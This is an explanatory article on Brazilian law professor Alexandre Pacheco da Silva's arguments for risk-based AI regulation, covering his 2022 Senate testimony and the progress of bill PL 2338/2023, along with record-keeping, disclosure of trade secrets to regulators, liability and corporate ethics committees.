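# Alexandre Pacheco da Silva on AI regulation in Brazil

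## Alexandre Pacheco da Silva, his research centre and Brazil's AI bills

Alexandre Pacheco da Silva is a Brazilian law professor who works on technology regulation. He teaches at FGV Direito SP, the São Paulo law school of the Fundação Getulio Vargas, and coordinates its Center for Education and Research in Innovation (CEPI, from its Portuguese name). His fullest public statement on artificial intelligence appears to be his testimony in the Brazilian Senate on 12 May 2022, when he argued that an AI law must go beyond general principles. Brazil had no general AI law at the time. The Senate has since passed a bill, PL 2338/2023 (PL stands for *projeto de lei*), but the lower house, the Chamber of Deputies, appears not to have voted on it by early December 2026.

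### Career and research centre

Silva earned his law degree and a master's in law and development at FGV Direito SP, where he has taught since 2012. His doctorate, from the State University of Campinas (Unicamp), is in scientific and technological policy. FGV Direito SP's staff page, *Alexandre Pacheco da Silva*, lists him as full-time permanent faculty. It also lists his courses, which range from data protection to startup financing, and two laboratories he founded.

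CEPI is a research centre inside the law school. Its work on AI deals with courts, public administration, the legal professions and the teaching of law. English-language pages translate its name differently. The law school uses "Center for Teaching and Research in Innovation", while the Gunda Werner Institute's *Guilherme Klafke, PhD* has "Education" instead of "Teaching" and the initials CERI.

In 2022 Marina Feferbaum coordinated the centre with Silva. His staff page lists his post without mentioning a colleague who shares it, so it is unclear whether the two still do the job together. The centre also has project leaders, including Guilherme Klafke, who holds a doctorate in constitutional law from the University of São Paulo. Because several people run projects, a document that CEPI issued as an institution is weaker evidence of Silva's opinion than something he said or signed himself.

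### Two ways to write an AI law

Most of the argument over Brazil's bills turns on a choice between two styles of legislation.

Principles-based regulation sets general aims, such as fairness or transparency, but doesn't specify how to meet them. For example, a law of this kind could require a bank that uses software to decide who gets a loan to be transparent, but leave open whether rejected customers should get a written explanation or whether a general notice on the website is enough. The bank would decide first, and a court or regulator might later review its choice.

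Risk-based regulation sets duties for uses of AI according to the harm they can do. Under such a law, a company whose program recommends films might have almost no duties. A bank's loan software could deny someone a home, so the bank might have to assess it for discrimination before using it and keep records of how it works. Legislators might ban a few of the most harmful uses outright.

A single law can combine the two approaches, which differ in whether the law specifies who must do what. PL 2338/2023 sorts AI systems by level of risk, but it also contains general commitments. Brasil de Fato, a Brazilian news outlet, reports that the bill requires regard for technological development, innovation, free enterprise and free competition.

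### The early bills and the Commission of Jurists

The federal government had AI on its agenda before Congress took up legislation. The Federal Senate's (Senado Federal) history of federal policy starts with a 2018 decree approving a national digital transformation strategy, followed by a 2020 ministerial order making AI a priority area. These measures set the government's own priorities, but rules for the companies and public bodies that use AI would have to come from a statute.

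Three early bills matter for Silva's testimony, and their official titles, as Senado Federal's *Complementação de Voto* gives them, show how much they had in common:

- PL 5051/2019, by Senator Styvenson Valentim, "establishes the principles" for the use of AI in Brazil.
- PL 21/2020, by Deputy Eduardo Bismarck, sets out foundations, principles and guidelines for developing and applying AI.
- PL 872/2021, by Senator Veneziano Vital do Rêgo, deals with ethical frameworks and guidelines.

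PL 21/2020 got furthest. The Chamber passed it and sent it to the Senate, which made it a serious candidate to become Brazil's AI law. It was very short for a law on such a broad subject, with ten articles according to a later Senado Federal report.

In 2022 the Senate appointed a group of legal experts, the Commission of Jurists (CJSUBIA in Portuguese), to draft a single text that could replace the three early bills. Silva testified on 12 May 2022, while the Senate was still looking for that replacement. He therefore addressed the three early bills and not PL 2338/2023, which did not exist until a year later.

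Silva made his proposals before the bill was written, so he could not have been endorsing or criticising it. He may have influenced it, but a resemblance between his proposals and the bill cannot alone establish that, because the same ideas were available elsewhere. For example, the European Commission had published its proposal for a risk-based AI law in April 2021.

### PL 2338/2023 in the Senate

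Senator Rodrigo Pacheco introduced the Commission of Jurists' draft as PL 2338/2023. He and Alexandre Pacheco da Silva are different people.

According to the official record, Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (2023), the Senate's presidency ordered in August 2023 that the new bill and related ones proceed together. They went to a temporary committee on AI, with Senator Eduardo Gomes as rapporteur. In the Brazilian Congress, a rapporteur studies the bill, decides which amendments to recommend and writes the version on which colleagues vote. Senators had filed 198 amendments by the start of December 2024. Gomes presented one revised version in July 2024 and several more between 28 November and 5 December.

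The committee postponed its decision in July after Senator Marcos Rogério asked for a delay. In September it held a hearing on self-regulation and good practice, a subject close to Silva's interest in how companies govern their technology. The speakers included a vice-president of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade body in Washington, and a lawyer for Brazil's National Confederation of Industry. Ronaldo Lemos, director of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, also took part.

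The committee approved Gomes's text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate passed it five days later. Senators Cleitinho, Eduardo Girão, Hamilton Mourão and Magno Malta are on record as opposing it.

First, the Senate adopted a substitute, which completely replaced the bill as Senator Pacheco had introduced it. Gomes's version includes some of the senators' amendments in full and others in part. A provision in the 2024 text may therefore be missing from the 2023 one, or the other way round, and "the bill" can mean either text.

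When the Senate passed PL 2338/2023, it archived the older proposals PL 5051/2019, PL 21/2020 and PL 872/2021, along with four other bills. None of the texts Silva discussed in 2022 can now become law in that form. His specific criticisms of them are of historical interest, but his general argument about how to write an AI law still applies to the bill that replaced them.

### The bill in the Chamber

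The Senate sent the bill to the Chamber for review on 17 March 2025. Under article 65 of the constitution, the Chamber can approve the Senate's text, reject it, or amend it and return it to the Senate.

The Chamber set up a special committee, with Deputy Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. The committee's programme, Câmara dos Deputados' *Plano de Trabalho* (2025), covered models of regulation, fundamental rights, the structure of AI governance, national competitiveness, generative AI and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. Ribeiro was to finish his report by 25 November 2025, and the committee was to debate and vote before the end of the year.

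The hearings followed the plan. Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a research and advocacy organisation that took part, counted 12 between 20 May and 30 September 2025. It interpreted them as pointing towards a Brazilian path, distinct from both American self-regulation and a more centralised European model. The hearings were long and varied, and one participant's interpretation does not show what a majority of deputies would vote for.

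The report did not go to plan. On 8 December 2025, before it was ready, the president sent Congress the government's own bill, now PL 6237/2025, to create the National System for the Development, Regulation and Governance of Artificial Intelligence (SIA). IAB Nacional's *Indicação nº 121/2025* (2025), a document from the Brazilian bar institute, explains that the SIA was already part of PL 2338/2023 and describes a structure led by the ANPD, the national data protection authority, which has since become a regulatory agency. CGI.br, the committee that steers internet governance in Brazil, describes coordination as one of the system's purposes.

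The likely reason for proposing the SIA again, when the main bill already contained it, is constitutional. In Brazil only the president may propose laws that create bodies in the federal administration or give them new duties, so a court could strike down an SIA that rested on a senator's bill alone. PL 6237/2025 would remove that weakness. It covers how the rules would be enforced, while most of the duties themselves are in PL 2338/2023.

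According to Brasil de Fato, the main bill would let existing agencies keep the leading role in their own sectors and give the SIA full powers to make rules, inspect and punish only where no sector regulator exists. A bank and a hospital could then answer to different authorities for similar software.

By June 2026 Ribeiro's report was more than six months late. On 9 June the Speaker of the Chamber, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Lins (2026), in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, quotes him citing the unfinished report, other business blocking the agenda, and the need to talk to the Senate. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* also reported this. The concern about the Senate follows from article 65, since changes that senators dislike could lead to another long round of negotiation.

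In July the trade outlet Startupi reported that Congress had put the vote off until after the October 2026 elections. Companies still lack a general statute on AI, but the general data protection law of 2018, the LGPD, applies whenever an AI system processes personal data. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) also points to strict demands from the Superior Electoral Court for the 2026 campaign, so its description of the result for companies as a regulatory vacuum is a little overstated.

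On 1 October the bill was still under discussion in the Chamber, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). The Senate's news service also mentions newer, narrower bills, including PL 846/2026, on AI governance in the public sector.

The most recent account of the rapporteur is a critical article of 27 November, *Deputado que relatou incentivos bilionários atua para enfraquecer PL das Big Techs* (Prado, 2026). It still identifies Ribeiro as rapporteur for AI regulation and reports that he favours more flexible obligations for the sector. It also notes that he visited Google, Meta and Microsoft on a publicly funded trip and was rapporteur for a bill giving tax breaks to data centres. In the article, Humberto Ribeiro, director of the campaign group Sleeping Giants Brasil, accuses the deputy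 of trying to hollow out AI regulation. These are opponents' charges, and only the wording of the deputy's report could settle them. It is unclear whether he has completed that report since June.

The Chamber did pass an important technology bill in the first days of December 2026, which is easy to confuse with this one. Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais* concerns that bill, which covers competition in digital markets. The Brazilian press calls it the "Big Tech bill". It gives the competition authority, Cade, more power over online platforms but does not set general rules for AI.

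The Senate's December 2024 text is therefore still the latest version of PL 2338/2023 that either house has approved, and the one to compare with Silva's proposals. If Ribeiro loosens its obligations, the bill could move back towards the general principles that Silva found insufficient in 2022.

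## Why he says principles are not enough, and what a risk-based law should add

Silva testified by video at the fourth meeting of the Commission of Jurists, on 12 May 2022. He was on panel 8, about the features that make an AI system reliable, such as security, accuracy and transparency. Juliano Maranhão, a professor and member of the commission, moderated. The other speakers were Diogo Cortiz of the Pontifical Catholic University of São Paulo, Fernanda Viegas of Google and Harvard, Rodolfo Avelino of the São Paulo college Insper, and the computer scientist Nina da Hora. The full transcript is in Senado Federal's *Ata da 4ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022).

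Silva based his case against a law of principles on the topic he had chosen to discuss, transparency and trade secrets. He asked how a law could get developers to look for social bias in their systems while still protecting their commercial secrets. He thought a bill made up mainly of principles did not adequately address this problem.

### From harmful decisions to the need for rules

His argument starts from the harm that unfair results from AI systems cause. Drawing on a 2020 study of fairness checklists by Madaio, Stark, Vaughan and Wallach, he said that these results deprive people of opportunities, distribute resources unequally and reinforce negative stereotypes. They can also damage the self-esteem of people exposed to offensive content and leave some groups under-represented.

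The commission had heard a Brazilian example of such harm earlier that morning. Jamila Venturini, of the digital rights group Derechos Digitales, described research on the government's emergency aid during the pandemic. An algorithm decided who received the money, with no human review or administrative appeal, and the disputes overloaded the courts. Some people missed out on the aid because of outdated databases and registration errors. A tool that looks for bias in a model wouldn't necessarily catch a wrong entry in a government register, so the example supports Silva's premise about harm better than it supports the remedy he had in mind.

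Silva then argued that principles don't change what developers do, or don't change it fast enough. Because they are abstract and general, they don't push companies to invest in detecting bias as quickly as people now expect. He gave no figures for this, but two other speakers on the panel offered some support. Viegas said that developers reuse models and datasets from project to project with almost no documentation, and that regulation could help a lot. Cortiz said that developers were starting to measure such problems during training, largely because academic conferences had begun asking researchers to state the ethical limits of their work when they submit a paper. This fits Silva's view, because a specific demand at the point of submission seems to have worked where general statements had not, although the demand came from conferences, not from a law.

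Principles can still have legal force because a court can enforce them after the fact. But a company might not learn what fairness required of its software until a court rules, years after the software was designed. Silva's claim is most convincing as a point about this delay.

Silva next explains why companies won't fill the gap by themselves. In the transcript, he says that large companies may be motivated by "custos habitacionais", or housing costs, and the phrase appears again later in the speech. He almost certainly said "custos reputacionais", or reputational costs, since housing costs make no sense in context. A well-known company can lose customers after a scandal over a discriminatory product. A new company has less reputation to lose, and Silva said it has several reasons to put off work on bias and improve its product instead.

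This is plausible, but again he offered no evidence, and there are exceptions in both directions. A start-up that sells software to a bank may have to meet the bank's standards, so the bank's concern for its own reputation helps protect the public. A large company may have little to fear from a bad reputation if its customers can't easily leave. Avelino told the panel that Amazon, Microsoft and Google held more than 60% of the world's cloud infrastructure, and he expected smaller firms to depend on the AI services of such companies. If he was right, reputation is a weak incentive even for some of the largest firms. That would make Silva's contrast between large and new companies less clear-cut, but it would strengthen his conclusion that the market needs outside pressure.

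Silva's premise that new companies neglect bias because they are short of money also creates a difficulty for him, because a legal duty to deal with bias will cost them proportionately more than it costs their large competitors. He didn't propose lighter duties for small companies. In its comments on PL 2338/2023, Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2025), an alliance of Brazilian digital rights groups, warns that if small companies were exempt, large groups could avoid the legal obligations by buying them after they had developed high-risk systems.

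Silva concluded that neither principles nor self-regulation would be enough, but he didn't reject either outright. He called principles fundamental, and he opposed regulation based exclusively on self-regulation.

### An authority to set levels of risk

He asked for any AI bill to act on at least three fronts:

1. An authority that sets criteria for assessing risk and defines levels of risk.
2. Duties to document AI systems in internal reports with restricted circulation, to test the systems and to reduce bias.
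3. Incentives for companies to set up their own governance structures, such as ethics committees.

Under Silva's plan, the authority would identify risks, grade them, and validate measures for reducing them. Companies could continue to develop these measures, and the authority could check a company's method and accept it for a given risk. Silva praised several existing projects, including AI Fairness 360, a set of software tools for detecting bias, and the Singapore government's model framework for AI governance.

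Silva wanted a central body mainly so that companies would deal with risks in a standard way, and others could compare their measures and build indicators from them. Without a standard, two banks might both report that their loan software is fair, when one has compared how often it approves men and women and the other has compared how often it wrongly rejects them. Both reports may be true, but a customer or a judge can't tell from them which bank's software is fairer.

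He became more convinced during the session that a public body should do this. When he first listed the three fronts, he said the body didn't have to be public, although he saw advantages if it was. A few minutes later he said it was important for the body to be public, and in the closing debate he called a public authority fundamental.

He was less specific about the levels. He named only one, "unacceptable risk", a term the European Commission had used in its 2021 proposal. He said that some systems may not be ready to enter the market because of their characteristics, but he gave no examples and didn't say how many other levels there should be. He also didn't say that the duties to keep records should apply only above a certain level. Maranhão, the moderator, made that connection, commenting that assessing risk suggested concentrating governance measures on high-risk systems. It is fair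 to call Silva's proposal risk-based, but the label comes partly from Maranhão's interpretation.

### One law for different technologies

Before Silva spoke, Cortiz had raised the most serious doubt about a general AI law. He sees AI as a field of knowledge, not a single technology. Face recognition and machine translation use different techniques, and the same technique can be harmless in one application and dangerous in another. An error in a football video game matters less than an error in a system that handles migration cases. Cortiz compared AI with energy, where people may install solar panels at home but may not enrich uranium. He therefore wanted regulation to start from types of application.

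So far this supports regulation by risk. Cortiz objected to detailed technical rules that would apply to everything. Maranhão asked him whether general standards were really impossible, since the standards organisation ISO had documents on AI bias and governance, and the engineers' institute IEEE had an ethics certification programme. Cortiz answered that a general framework would have to be broad, and would probably look like the lists of principles that companies and international organisations already publish. If legislators made it more specific, they might demand something that is easy in computer vision but impossible in language processing. His extreme example was a technical standard that fixes the number of electrical sockets per square metre.

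Maranhão also asked Silva whether the law could classify risks in general, by type of application, or whether each sector, such as medicine, telecommunications or education, would need its own classification.

In the few minutes he had to reply, Silva said a general framework was important because it could specify what every company, whatever its sector, should record about its systems, when and in what form. Regulators could then compare companies and find out which good practices work in every sector and which are specific to one. He agreed with Cortiz that the framework must contain principles, but he also wanted concrete rules, such as "this type of information you will have to collect". Sectors could add their own requirements, under a public authority.

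This deals with part of Cortiz's objection. A hospital and a bank can both record when they tested a system, on which groups of people, and what they changed afterwards, even if the tests have nothing in common. But Cortiz had also said that measures of bias that work well for images work less well for language. With the indicators Silva hoped for, an authority could therefore check fairly easily whether companies had tested their systems, but it would struggle to compare how fair the systems were.

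He didn't say whether the risk levels themselves should be general or sectoral. His answer on information suggests a general scale with details for each sector, but that is an inference.

### The joint submission of June 2022

On 10 June 2022, the last day the commission accepted written contributions, CEPI sent one jointly with IP.rec, a non-profit research institute on law and technology in Recife. IP.rec e CEPI FGV Direito SP's *Contribuição Conjunta à Comissão de Juristas* (2022) lists Silva and Marina Feferbaum as CEPI's coordinators, along with eight other people on the centre's team. IP.rec had its own coordinators and staff, so the text is a joint position and not Silva's alone.

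The submission agrees with his testimony that principles are not enough. It calls for a law that goes beyond the "principle-based" character of PL 21/2020, and gives a reason he had not, which is that legislators shouldn't pass an AI law just to have one. A special law is worth passing if it settles doubts and fills gaps left by other laws, and general principles do little of either. The submission adds that existing laws don't seem to conflict in ways that courts couldn't resolve, although this might take time.

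The two organisations wanted the law to define human intervention, for example, rather than merely invoke it as a principle. They wanted the person operating a system to be able to modify an automated decision, and they wanted this to be compulsory for high-risk uses, such as those in health. They also proposed rewording the principle of non-discrimination to allow affirmative action, and objected to the way PL 21/2020 emphasised the benefits of AI. They argued that efficiency and speed don't give anyone permanent permission to use a system, and that whoever relies on such benefits should be able to prove them.

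The submission puts sectors first, whereas in the hearing Silva started from a common framework and let sectors add to it. The submission recommends that legislators consider the different experience of education, work and health, and discuss the levels of risk sector by sector for each type of use. The law would need to give health data special protection and give companies legal certainty about when they may reuse sensitive patient data to train AI. The two approaches are compatible, but a legislator who followed the submission might end up with several risk scales and lose some of the comparability that mattered to Silva.

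Silva had not said which body should be the authority. The submission begins with the question of whether Brazil needs a new body or whether an existing one could take the role. One option it mentions, but does not firmly recommend, is to turn the ANPD, the data protection authority, into a regulatory agency with a specialised directorate for AI. Whichever body became the authority would need a guaranteed source of income, independence in its decisions and the participation of different sectors of society.

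### Risk levels and supervision in PL 2338/2023

A quick web search turned up no later comment by Silva on PL 2338/2023, though he may well have made some. The bill can still be compared with what he and CEPI asked for in 2022.

The Senate's text goes beyond principles. FIEMG's *Privacidade em Pauta* (2025), a guide to the approved text from the industry federation of Minas Gerais, has separate chapters on rights, risk categories and the governance of AI systems. Article 13 covers excessive risk and article 14 covers high risk. The Senate held a hearing on these categories on 1 July 2024. According to Senado Federal's *Pauta da 17ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024), the agenda included how to define them and how to carry out a preliminary assessment of a system. The guests included a director of the Brazilian software companies' association and the founder of an AI start-up.

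"Excessive risk" is close to Silva's "unacceptable risk", but the justification is different. He spoke of systems that might not be ready for the market, which suggests that a developer could improve one and try again. Coalizão Direitos na Rede says article 13 bans systems so harmful to fundamental rights that their potential benefits can't outweigh the damage. On that reasoning, more testing wouldn't be enough to make a banned use legal.

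The other difference is who sets the criteria. Silva wanted an authority to create them, but the Senate wrote lists into the bill, which made them a matter for political negotiation. A late report by the Senate's rapporteur describes two attempts by Senator Mecias de Jesus to shorten the lists. One amendment would have taken systems used in the administration of justice off the high-risk list if a human supervised them. The other would have deleted the provision that treats remote biometric identification as an excessive risk. Lists in a statute give companies and citizens something definite to rely on, but Congress can be slow to correct them. The alliance says that items can be added to the list in article 13 but not removed, so it is easier to update the list for new dangers than for old ones that turn out to have been exaggerated.

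On supervision, the bill is close to what Silva said in the closing debate. Its risk categories are general, but much of the supervision within the SIA is sectoral. This is one possible answer to Maranhão's question. The ANPD's lead role and its change into a regulatory agency match the option in the joint submission, but the ANPD also campaigned for a role of its own. In May 2024, it argued for a "hybrid" system of regulation and noted that this agreed with a proposal Senator Eduardo Gomes, the rapporteur, had presented on 24 April (ANPD, 2024).

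It is harder to check whether the bills provide the independence called for in the submission, because part of the structure is in the government's separate bill, PL 6237/2025. The text in Presidência da República's *Mensagem 1.845* (2025) includes a council for AI, the CBIA, which would approve guidelines and policies. The council would first have to consult the bodies that make up the SIA, but their technical contributions would not bind it, so it could adopt a policy against the regulators' advice. How far this would limit the regulators' independence depends on whether the council's guidelines bind them.

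For the Chamber there is nothing to compare yet, because no version of its own appears to have been published.

### The case for a lighter law

The best argument for a law of principles is that technology changes faster than statutes. IAB, the Brazilian bar institute, makes this argument in an opinion on the July 2024 version of PL 2338/2023. It says regulation should not rest on technological standards, because such rules would quickly become obsolete, and that the law should regulate how people use the technology through guidelines and general principles. The institute considered the bill extremely complex and criticised its deep technical regulation, including the risk categories.

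Recent history supports the point about obsolescence. Silva testified six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and a list of risky uses written that day would probably have left out general-purpose chatbots. Of his proposals, a list of high-risk uses would become outdated much faster than a duty to record what tests a company has carried out, because that duty doesn't depend on any particular technique. This is a reason to let an authority revise the list, as he proposed.

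IAB also wants more than principles, and combines them with agile enforcement and guarantees for users' rights. This position is stronger than the one Silva attacked, because a regulator that applied principles quickly would remove some of the delay that, in his account, made them ineffective. The remaining disagreement is about whether a company should be able to find its duties in the law before it builds a system or learn them from the regulator's decisions.

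Businesses usually value knowing in advance what the law requires, but some of the bill's critics doubt that it would help them. An article in Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) warned in May that a law meant to provide predictability could do the opposite if the Chamber kept the text as it was. The concern has some merit, because a company would have to work out which risk category its product belongs to and might have to deal with both its sector's agency and the ANPD. Under a law of principles, it would have fewer obligations but would have to guess what "fair" or "transparent" means for its product. For a start-up without a legal department, a short list of compulsory records might well be easier to follow than an open-ended duty to be fair, while a long list could take up time and money it doesn't have. Silva left the length of the list open, telling the commission that they could discuss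 the degree of detail.

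## Transparency, trade secrets and governance inside companies

To reconcile transparency with trade secrets, Silva proposed that companies keep detailed records, show an authority only part of them, and set up internal bodies to supervise the work. He discussed those internal bodies again a year later in a book chapter written with Marina Feferbaum.

### Data and decisions

Pacheco da Silva distinguishes between an AI system's data, which he calls the raw material, and its model, the mathematical structure that finds correlations in the data and draws conclusions from them. In the Senado Federal's transcript, he therefore separates transparency about the data a system uses from transparency about how it decides.

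A lender, for example, might tell applicants that its software looks at their income, past debts and postcode. Applicants would know something about the data, but not how much the postcode counted or whether it counted more when income was low.

In May 2022, Silva thought that the law had made significant progress on data and that companies had put up little resistance to disclosing it. The subject has become more contentious since. In its *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (2025), Data Privacy Brasil complains that X, LinkedIn and Meta automatically use their users' personal data to train AI, and that people who want to object run into obstacles.

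Silva expected the main conflict to be over decisions, because that is where trade secrets matter most. A competitor learns fairly little from a list of inputs, but the company may have spent its money on working out how the model combines them. He considered it entirely fair for the law to protect that investment, but recognised that this protection makes it harder to understand a decision that someone believes is unjust.

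Limited technical understanding is an obstacle to transparency too. Fernanda Viegas of Google told the same panel that even the experts who build these systems don't fully understand them. She said they could sometimes explain a single decision, but couldn't yet give a general explanation of a whole model. Silva accepted that the tools needed to explain some models didn't exist yet. Some decisions would therefore remain unexplained even if trade secrets were abolished, which is a good reason to ask companies for other kinds of information as well.

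### What companies would have to record

Silva wanted the law to require records of:

- how the company built the system, including the models it used, the training, the tests, the measures of performance and any trials with users
- the data, including its sources, its characteristics, how well it represents different groups, and whether the company considered vulnerable groups
- the steps the company took against unfair results, such as improving the data or applying techniques that reduce bias.

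These records would help a court or authority judge a disputed decision later, since a decision that seems unjust to the person affected is not necessarily illegal. They would also let a company prove that it had acted in good faith and taken care. Silva thought the law should state that this proof can reduce the company's liability.

Pacheco da Silva didn't say how long companies should keep the records. IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP's *Contribuição Conjunta à Comissão de Juristas sobre a Proposta de Regulamentação* (2022), the joint submission that followed his testimony, suggests keeping documents on reducing risk for at least two years, and gives two years as an example for training data. Authorities could ask for longer. Two years looks short, because Brazilian law generally allows people three years to claim compensation in civil cases and five in consumer cases. A company could therefore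 lawfully delete its records before the person it harmed had gone to court.

### Full or limited disclosure

Silva saw two ways to give an authority access to information about an AI system. Under full disclosure, a company would provide everything about the system, and the authority would promise to keep it confidential. Under limited disclosure, the company would explain in general terms how the system works, and in much more detail what it had done to prevent bias and other problems.

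He preferred limited disclosure because of the risk of leaks, and said a promise of confidentiality would not be enough to prevent the damage a leak could do. The concern is reasonable because a company can't restore a secret once its competitors have read it, and an authority that stored many companies' models would be an attractive target for hackers.

However, he gave no evidence of how often regulators leak such material. Governments already accept this risk when medicines regulators and competition authorities handle valuable commercial secrets. Limited disclosure wouldn't remove the risk, because outsiders could learn where a company's system fails from a detailed account of its tests.

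### An invented example: a rejected job applicant

In a hypothetical case, a supermarket chain develops software, trained on its past hiring decisions, that scores job applicants from 0 to 100 and automatically rejects anyone below 60. Ana, who spent three years at home after having a child, scores 54. She suspects the software penalises career breaks, which would affect mothers more than fathers.

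The chain has kept the records Silva wanted. In tests before the launch, 40% of men passed, but only 30% of women. After the developers improved the training data, 37% of women passed. Nobody tested what happened to applicants with career breaks.

With full disclosure, the authority could run Ana's application again, replacing the break with three years of work and leaving everything else the same. If her score rose to 63, the authority would know that she had failed because of the break. It could repeat the test on thousands of applications to see whether this happened to mothers more often. It might still not find out why the model had learned to penalise breaks, and a court would have to decide whether the penalty was illegal.

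With limited disclosure, the authority would learn that the software compares applicants' education and experience with those of earlier recruits. It would also see the full account of the tests, and so learn that the chain had looked for a difference between men and women and reduced it, but had never checked career breaks. But it couldn't run Ana's application again, so it couldn't tell whether she was rejected because of her career break.

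Silva wanted the records to help judge both how careful the chain was and what happened to Ana, but limited disclosure thus works well for the first purpose and badly for the second. He seems to have seen the problem, because he added that some information about the system could help establish why an unwanted decision had occurred. He didn't say how much information, or who would decide.

One way to fill this gap would be to make limited disclosure the default and let the authority test a system on the company's own computers after a complaint. The authority wouldn't need a copy of the model, so a leak from the authority's files would do less damage. The company would still have its full internal records, which a court could order it to produce.

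### What the LGPD already offers

Ana would already have some rights under article 20 of the LGPD, the data protection law. It lets people request a review of decisions based solely on automated processing of their personal data. The company must give them clear information about the criteria and procedures it used, but it may withhold trade secrets. If it does, the ANPD may audit the system for discrimination.

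Maranhão, the panel's moderator, asked Silva whether an AI law should go further than this, since article 20 merely sets explanation and secrecy against each other. Silva replied that the duty to inform doesn't cover whether a company has tested its system or done anything about bias. If companies don't have to produce that information, he said, it won't be part of the audit. Auditors may then find different documents at each company and have trouble comparing problems within a sector or between sectors. He concluded that the rule would be hard to apply without a law to provide the means for audits.

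This is probably his most useful point about existing law. The supermarket chain could refuse to reveal its criteria, and an auditor might then find no record of any test. A duty to keep records would fix that, and it would mainly cover information less sensitive than the model. The duty would help Ana less, because she wants to know why she didn't get the job.

IP.rec and CEPI FGV Direito SP take a firmer line on secrecy than Silva did. They recognise that trade secrets give companies an important competitive advantage, but say that they shouldn't justify a lack of transparency or responsibility, especially where systems perform functions that matter to the public. They also consider explainability fundamental and say developers should build it into a system's structure. One of their examples is a digital platform that excludes a worker without a clear reason.

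### Records and the public

Nina da Hora, the computer scientist who spoke after Silva, supports model cards, which are short standard descriptions of a model and its limits. But she said that such documentation doesn't reach most people, because those outside the field won't understand it. She gave the example of someone who reads an advertisement claiming that face recognition is safer than a password, and then can't open the app because it doesn't recognise them. This person needs an explanation of something other than the algorithm.

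The objection applies even more strongly to Silva's records than to model cards, because he wanted them to be internal reports with restricted circulation. The public would benefit only indirectly, through what an authority or a court did with them.

More openness wouldn't solve this on its own. Viegas described how Google's flight search tried to get users to trust its price forecasts. A plain recommendation to buy that day sounded like a sales pitch. The team then showed users all the details, including a 75% chance that the price would rise by $17 within five days, and users found it confusing and stressful. They began to trust the feature when it showed whether the current price was low, typical or high for that route. Companies would need to write separate explanations for the public and test them on the intended users.

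The joint submission takes account of this by calling for transparency that is precise and usable rather than exhaustive, and suited to what its recipients can process. That would complement Silva's records, since an authority could check a company's simple explanation against its technical documents.

Viegas also wanted incentives for companies to share what had and hadn't worked against bias. Restricted reports could hinder this unless the authority published the general lessons without identifying the companies.

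### Can good records reduce liability?

Silva said that a company's efforts against bias could count as a mitigating factor when it is held responsible. The joint submission says that fault-based liability is inadequate for AI under any circumstances. These positions seem to conflict, because if a company must pay regardless of fault, evidence of its care should make no difference.

They can be reconciled if the records affect something other than the victim's compensation. The records could affect fines, since the LGPD already requires the ANPD to consider good faith and internal safeguards when it sets a penalty. They could also affect how companies divide the costs. If the supermarket chain had bought its software, it could compensate Ana in full and then use the developer's records to argue about who should bear the loss. Records might also show that a system hadn't caused the harm, which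 can matter even under strict liability.

The positions are incompatible if a careful company could pay its victim less. Silva didn't specify which kind of responsibility he meant, so he may have had compensation in mind. He also spoke for himself in May, while the June submission was a joint text that may have involved compromise.

IP.rec and CEPI wrote in their submission that trial versions developed in a regulatory sandbox might not be subject to strict liability under Brazil's consumer code. They were therefore willing to consider softer rules for at least one controlled setting, which makes their position a little less absolute than the submission's wording suggests.

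One practical argument for giving companies some reward for honest documentation is that they might otherwise test less, since a record of failed tests helps a claimant's lawyer. Lower fines would give them that reward without making Ana bear the cost.

### Technological governance

Silva and Feferbaum's chapter opens *Ética, Governança e Inteligência Artificial* (2023), a collection they edited with Alexandre Zavaglia Coelho and Ana Carolina Rodrigues Dias Silveira. *Resumo Ética, Governança e Inteligência Artificial*, a summary of the book by the training company Grupo Treinar, outlines their argument, though not in their exact wording.

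They criticise what they call the fallacy of exceptionalism, the idea that AI is so new and unexpected that the law has no way to deal with it. In their view, technology has long caused similar problems, and the law already has tools or analogies for them. People foresee the harm but are slow to act.

Their main case involves Latanya Sweeney, a computer scientist at Harvard. A Google search for her name brought up an advertisement falsely suggesting that she had been arrested. She studied the problem and reported in 2013 that such advertisements appeared more often with names given mainly to Black Americans. According to Grupo Treinar, the book suggests that Google or the advertiser, Instant Checkmate, could have had a department or committee concerned with the negative effects of its business model.

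A committee might not have found the cause. Sweeney couldn't determine whether the pattern came from the advertiser's choices, Google's software or the advertisements that users tended to click on. A committee at either company would have seen only some of these factors, but it could at least have run the same searches, and it would have had internal data that she lacked.

Silva and Feferbaum describe technological governance as a layer between ethics and legal regulation. It consists of the policies, procedures and standards by which an organisation controls its own technology. They use the airbag as an example. The belief that a car should protect its passengers belongs to ethics, and a law that makes airbags compulsory is regulation. Governance is what manufacturers did in between, when they tested airbags, discussed them internally and began installing them voluntarily.

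The airbag example explains the term well but also exposes a weakness. Airbags protect the people who buy the car, so a manufacturer can advertise them and charge for them. Testing hiring software for bias protects applicants like Ana, who aren't the customers, so companies have less reason to do it voluntarily, as Silva had told the Senate. Airbags also took a long time to become standard. Brazil's 2009 law requiring airbags applied to all new cars only in 2014, decades after manufacturers had started selling them.

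The chapter holds that existing law already has suitable tools, and Silva's comments on article 20 suggest that this is compatible with the case for a special AI law. Brazil already had a right to information and a power to audit, and he wanted a new law to supply the records needed to make them work.

### Ethics committees

In the Senate, Silva's main example of internal governance was the ethics committee. A committee could help developers choose measures against bias, draft internal policies and make teams more diverse. It could also check the quality of the records, which is important because a company that writes its own documentation has an interest in making itself look good.

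He drew on health care, where research ethics committees are well established and other commissions review patients' records when something may have gone wrong. In Brazil, the ethics committees are compulsory at least for research on people, and the review commissions are compulsory at least for health institutions. His examples are therefore better evidence for compulsory committees than for the incentives he proposed.

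The joint submission, IP.rec e CEPI FGV Direito SP, would require a committee at organisations whose main business is developing AI and at those that use it for decisions that significantly affect people. Members should be culturally, ethnically and socially diverse, and could come from outside the organisation.

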